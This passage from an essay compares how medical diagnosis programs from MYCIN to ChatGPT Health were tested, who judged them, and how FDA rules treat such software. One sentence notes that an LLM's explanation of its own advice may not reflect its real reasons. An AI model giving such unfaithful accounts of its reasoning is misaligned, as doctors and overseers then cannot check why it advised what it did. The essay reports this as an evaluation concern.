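INTERNIST-1's builders chose to hold it back. Miller and colleagues called it a research tool and listed what it still needed, including a way to explain its reasoning. After those improvements, they wanted a prospective trial, using new patients instead of solved cases, to compare the program with clinicians on accuracy, cost and danger to the patient.

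The repairs were too much work. Pople designed a richer way of describing diseases, but using it would have meant rewriting the knowledge base. According to Miller, Myers said he had already given the project ten years and did not have another hundred left in him. Miller and Myers kept the old knowledge base and built QMR around it.

Before anyone planned to sell QMR, the team gave free copies to doctors who signed up for three half-day sessions at a meeting of the American College of Physicians. The team found that even very capable doctors could not use the program productively after a one-hour lecture, and that they had to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. A developer should learn this kind of thing at step 5. In 1990 Fred Masarie, one of QMR's programmers, left the university to form a company that marketed it. Miller thinks sales eventually faltered because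 the buyers did not get enough training.

The project also published a prospective evaluation of a diagnostic consultation service in 1989. But Friedman's team did not publish its trial of how doctors' diagnoses changed with QMR until 1999, about nine years after the program went on sale.

### What OpenAI had published

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. It had already published HealthBench, and its staff had helped write the first Penda study, but neither HealthBench nor the study had tested ChatGPT Health.

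In the launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that physicians had commented on its models' answers over 600,000 times, and that it used HealthBench to evaluate the model behind the product. The announcement gave no scores and described no trial with patients. Health Tech World's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* reported that OpenAI had also used HealthBench to train the product, which the announcement does not mention. If OpenAI did so, a high HealthBench score would be weaker evidence, because the same benchmark would have been used for both training and evaluation.

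OpenAI also wrote that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But the physicians' comments had shaped how urgently the product encouraged people to see a clinician, which is a form of triage.

OpenAI at first offered ChatGPT Health only to a small group from a waiting list, so relatively few people had it when the first independent safety test appeared 47 days later, on 23 February. Mount Sinai stated in its press release about the test, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health. That figure is almost certainly for ChatGPT as a whole, which is how Medical Economics (2026) reported it.

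On 23 July OpenAI began giving adults across the United States access to Health in ChatGPT. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians tested it extensively before release, but does not give their results. It does report that all of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, which is still step 4 evidence for a product at step 9.

### Builders, testers and judges

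Outsiders did not run the best-known trials of the early systems. The builders did:

| Test | Built by | Run by | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN, 1979 | Stanford | The MYCIN team | Eight outside specialists, blinded |
| INTERNIST-1, 1982 | University of Pittsburgh | Its builders | Its builders, using the pathologists' findings |
| QMR, 1999 | University of Pittsburgh | Friedman's team, at centres that had not developed it | Comparison with diagnoses already established |
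| Babylon, 2018 | Babylon | Mostly Babylon staff | A senior physician, blinded to the source of the diagnoses |
| HealthBench, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | GPT-4.1, using physicians' rubrics |
| ChatGPT Health, 2026 | OpenAI | Mount Sinai | Comparison with answers set by three physicians on the research team |
| AMIE in a clinic, 2026 | Google | Google and Beth Israel Deaconess | Internists, who rated the plans blind |

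The MYCIN team ran its own trial but had other people choose the patients and grade the prescriptions, the steps most open to bias. INTERNIST-1's builders controlled almost every part of their test, including which cases were used and which diagnoses counted as major.

Even so, they concluded that their program was not good enough for clinical use. They had nothing to sell in 1982, and the program's failures gave them a research plan for its successor. Babylon's staff, by contrast, tested a product their company was promoting, and the company announced that the product matched doctors. Two cases do not prove a rule, but a reader should ask what the testers stood to gain as well as who employed them.

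Outside tests have sometimes changed how well a system appeared to work. AAPHelp did much worse in Copenhagen than in Leeds, a difference its builders could not have found by testing only their own patients. But outside testers also make mistakes, and striking results bring them attention. Mount Sinai told the press that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care, without mentioning that the figure came from two scenarios.

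The press release also describes the physicians who set the correct answers as independent. They were independent of OpenAI and at first worked separately from one another, but they belonged to the team running the test. MYCIN's judges did not belong to the team that tested it.

Outsiders usually cannot test a program until its developer releases it, but their results now appear much sooner after release. Berner's comparison of QMR with three other programs appeared about four years after QMR went on sale, while Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health appeared less than seven weeks after launch. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not on the Mount Sinai team, said in Mount Sinai's press release that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional".

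### Grants and customers

Early developers had few users and needed to win over sceptical doctors. The MYCIN team thought a program would be more credible if good studies came before its release. They also had academic reasons to publish, and a failure could interest other researchers as much as a success.

But grants did not pay for the whole sequence. Miller explained that funding agencies lose interest once a project becomes ongoing development instead of new research. Its developers must then get support from their own institution, give the program away and charge for maintenance, or sell it through a company. Funding therefore tended to run out just as a program became ready for the large studies of step 7. Miller later received royalties from QMR and gave most of them to charity.

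A large technology company can afford those studies but has less reason to wait for them. Its customers are already asking medical questions, and a trial could delay the product or produce a bad result. The trial may also be out of date by the time it ends, as Penda's trial of GPT-4o partly was.

Lawsuits may instead push developers to do more testing before release. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports on a case that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a license and failing to protect people who ask for health advice. If courts hold developers responsible for such harm, testing before release will look cheaper than being sued.

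### What American law requires

In December 2016 Congress removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers of devices may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that a program giving medical advice must meet to escape the definition:

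- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on the program.

The FDA has changed its reading of these conditions several times. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists drafts in 2017 and 2019, a final version in 2022 and a replacement in January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency had earlier considered patients and caregivers as well as professionals, but the 2022 version dealt largely with professionals.

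The 2026 version is more lenient toward programs that give a doctor a single diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. Such a program still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

Some of the agency's examples closely resemble the old expert systems. A program would generally not need FDA review if it gave a doctor a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, much as INTERNIST-1 did, or if it recommended a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

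The FDA would probably treat MYCIN's advice on meningitis differently, because meningitis needs urgent treatment. The agency does not expect a doctor making a critical, time-sensitive decision to have time to review the program's reasons. Faruq and Deoras add that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the program did not prompt her.

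It is less clear what a doctor can review when the advice comes from an LLM. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the program, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies. This would help a doctor see whether they had tested it on patients like hers, but not why it suggested a particular disease for the patient in front of her. A doctor using MYCIN could type HOW to read the rules behind its advice, whereas an LLM's explanation of its own advice may not give the real reasons.

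### Chatbots for patients

The 2016 exemption covers advice to professionals only. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers about prevention, diagnosis or treatment meets the definition of a device. Not every such product needs approval, because under other policies the agency chooses not to regulate some low-risk software.

The developer's stated purpose also matters. The law has a separate exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, which may help it argue that the product is not a device. That argument is stronger when someone asks for an exercise plan than when someone with worsening asthma asks whether to go to hospital.

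The FDA loosened its approach just as OpenAI was launching the product. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency issued new guidance on 6 January without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of that size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (Sheppard Mullin, 2026) reports that the next day the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The version of the new guidance issued later that month still refers developers to an international document on the same subject.

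In August the FDA (2026) asked for views on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, including what developers should show before release and how to monitor products afterwards. Its discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A chatbot that explains a cholesterol result to a patient before an appointment would rank low on both, while one that a patient consults alone about chest pain would rank much higher.

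*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Groups representing providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Developers would then pay for the testing, but they would also be testing their own products unless the FDA asked for outside evaluators. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question how far the agency's authority extends over devices that can do a doctor's job.

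### The case for early release

People who cannot easily see a doctor may lose the most if regulators delay a useful tool. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include AI developers, argued in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that generative AI could improve diagnosis and give underserved communities better access to care. It warned that rules that are too strict or too loose could keep helpful products from patients.

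For someone without a doctor, the alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine or nothing. Bean and colleagues made roughly that comparison with 2024 models and found that people using the models chose the right level of care no more often than people using their normal resources. Newer models may do better. OpenAI could have strengthened its case by repeating the comparison with ChatGPT Health, but it offered no such comparison at either launch.

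OpenAI can also point out that holding back its health product would not have stopped people from asking ChatGPT about their health. By July more than 300 million people were doing so every week, according to OpenAI. Even among people with access to the separate health space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. Connecting a person's medical records might also improve some of the answers.

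Some harms are also too rare to find before release. AMIE had no safety stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. By the same reasoning, a developer would need about 30,000 conversations without a serious failure to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. If 300 million people a week used a chatbot that seriously failed 1 in 10,000 of them, it would fail 30,000 people every week.

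This is a good reason to release a product in stages and keep watching it, as the MYCIN team had proposed for step 6. But the developer then has to count the failures and share the count. When OpenAI described what it had learned from its early users, it said they found it inconvenient to move to a separate space, but it gave no figures on how often they had received unsafe advice.

Developers should still look for common harms, even though rare ones are hard to find. The Mount Sinai team collected its main results in three days, so OpenAI could have paid outsiders to run a similar test with more than two emergencies before the launch, and published the results with the announcement.
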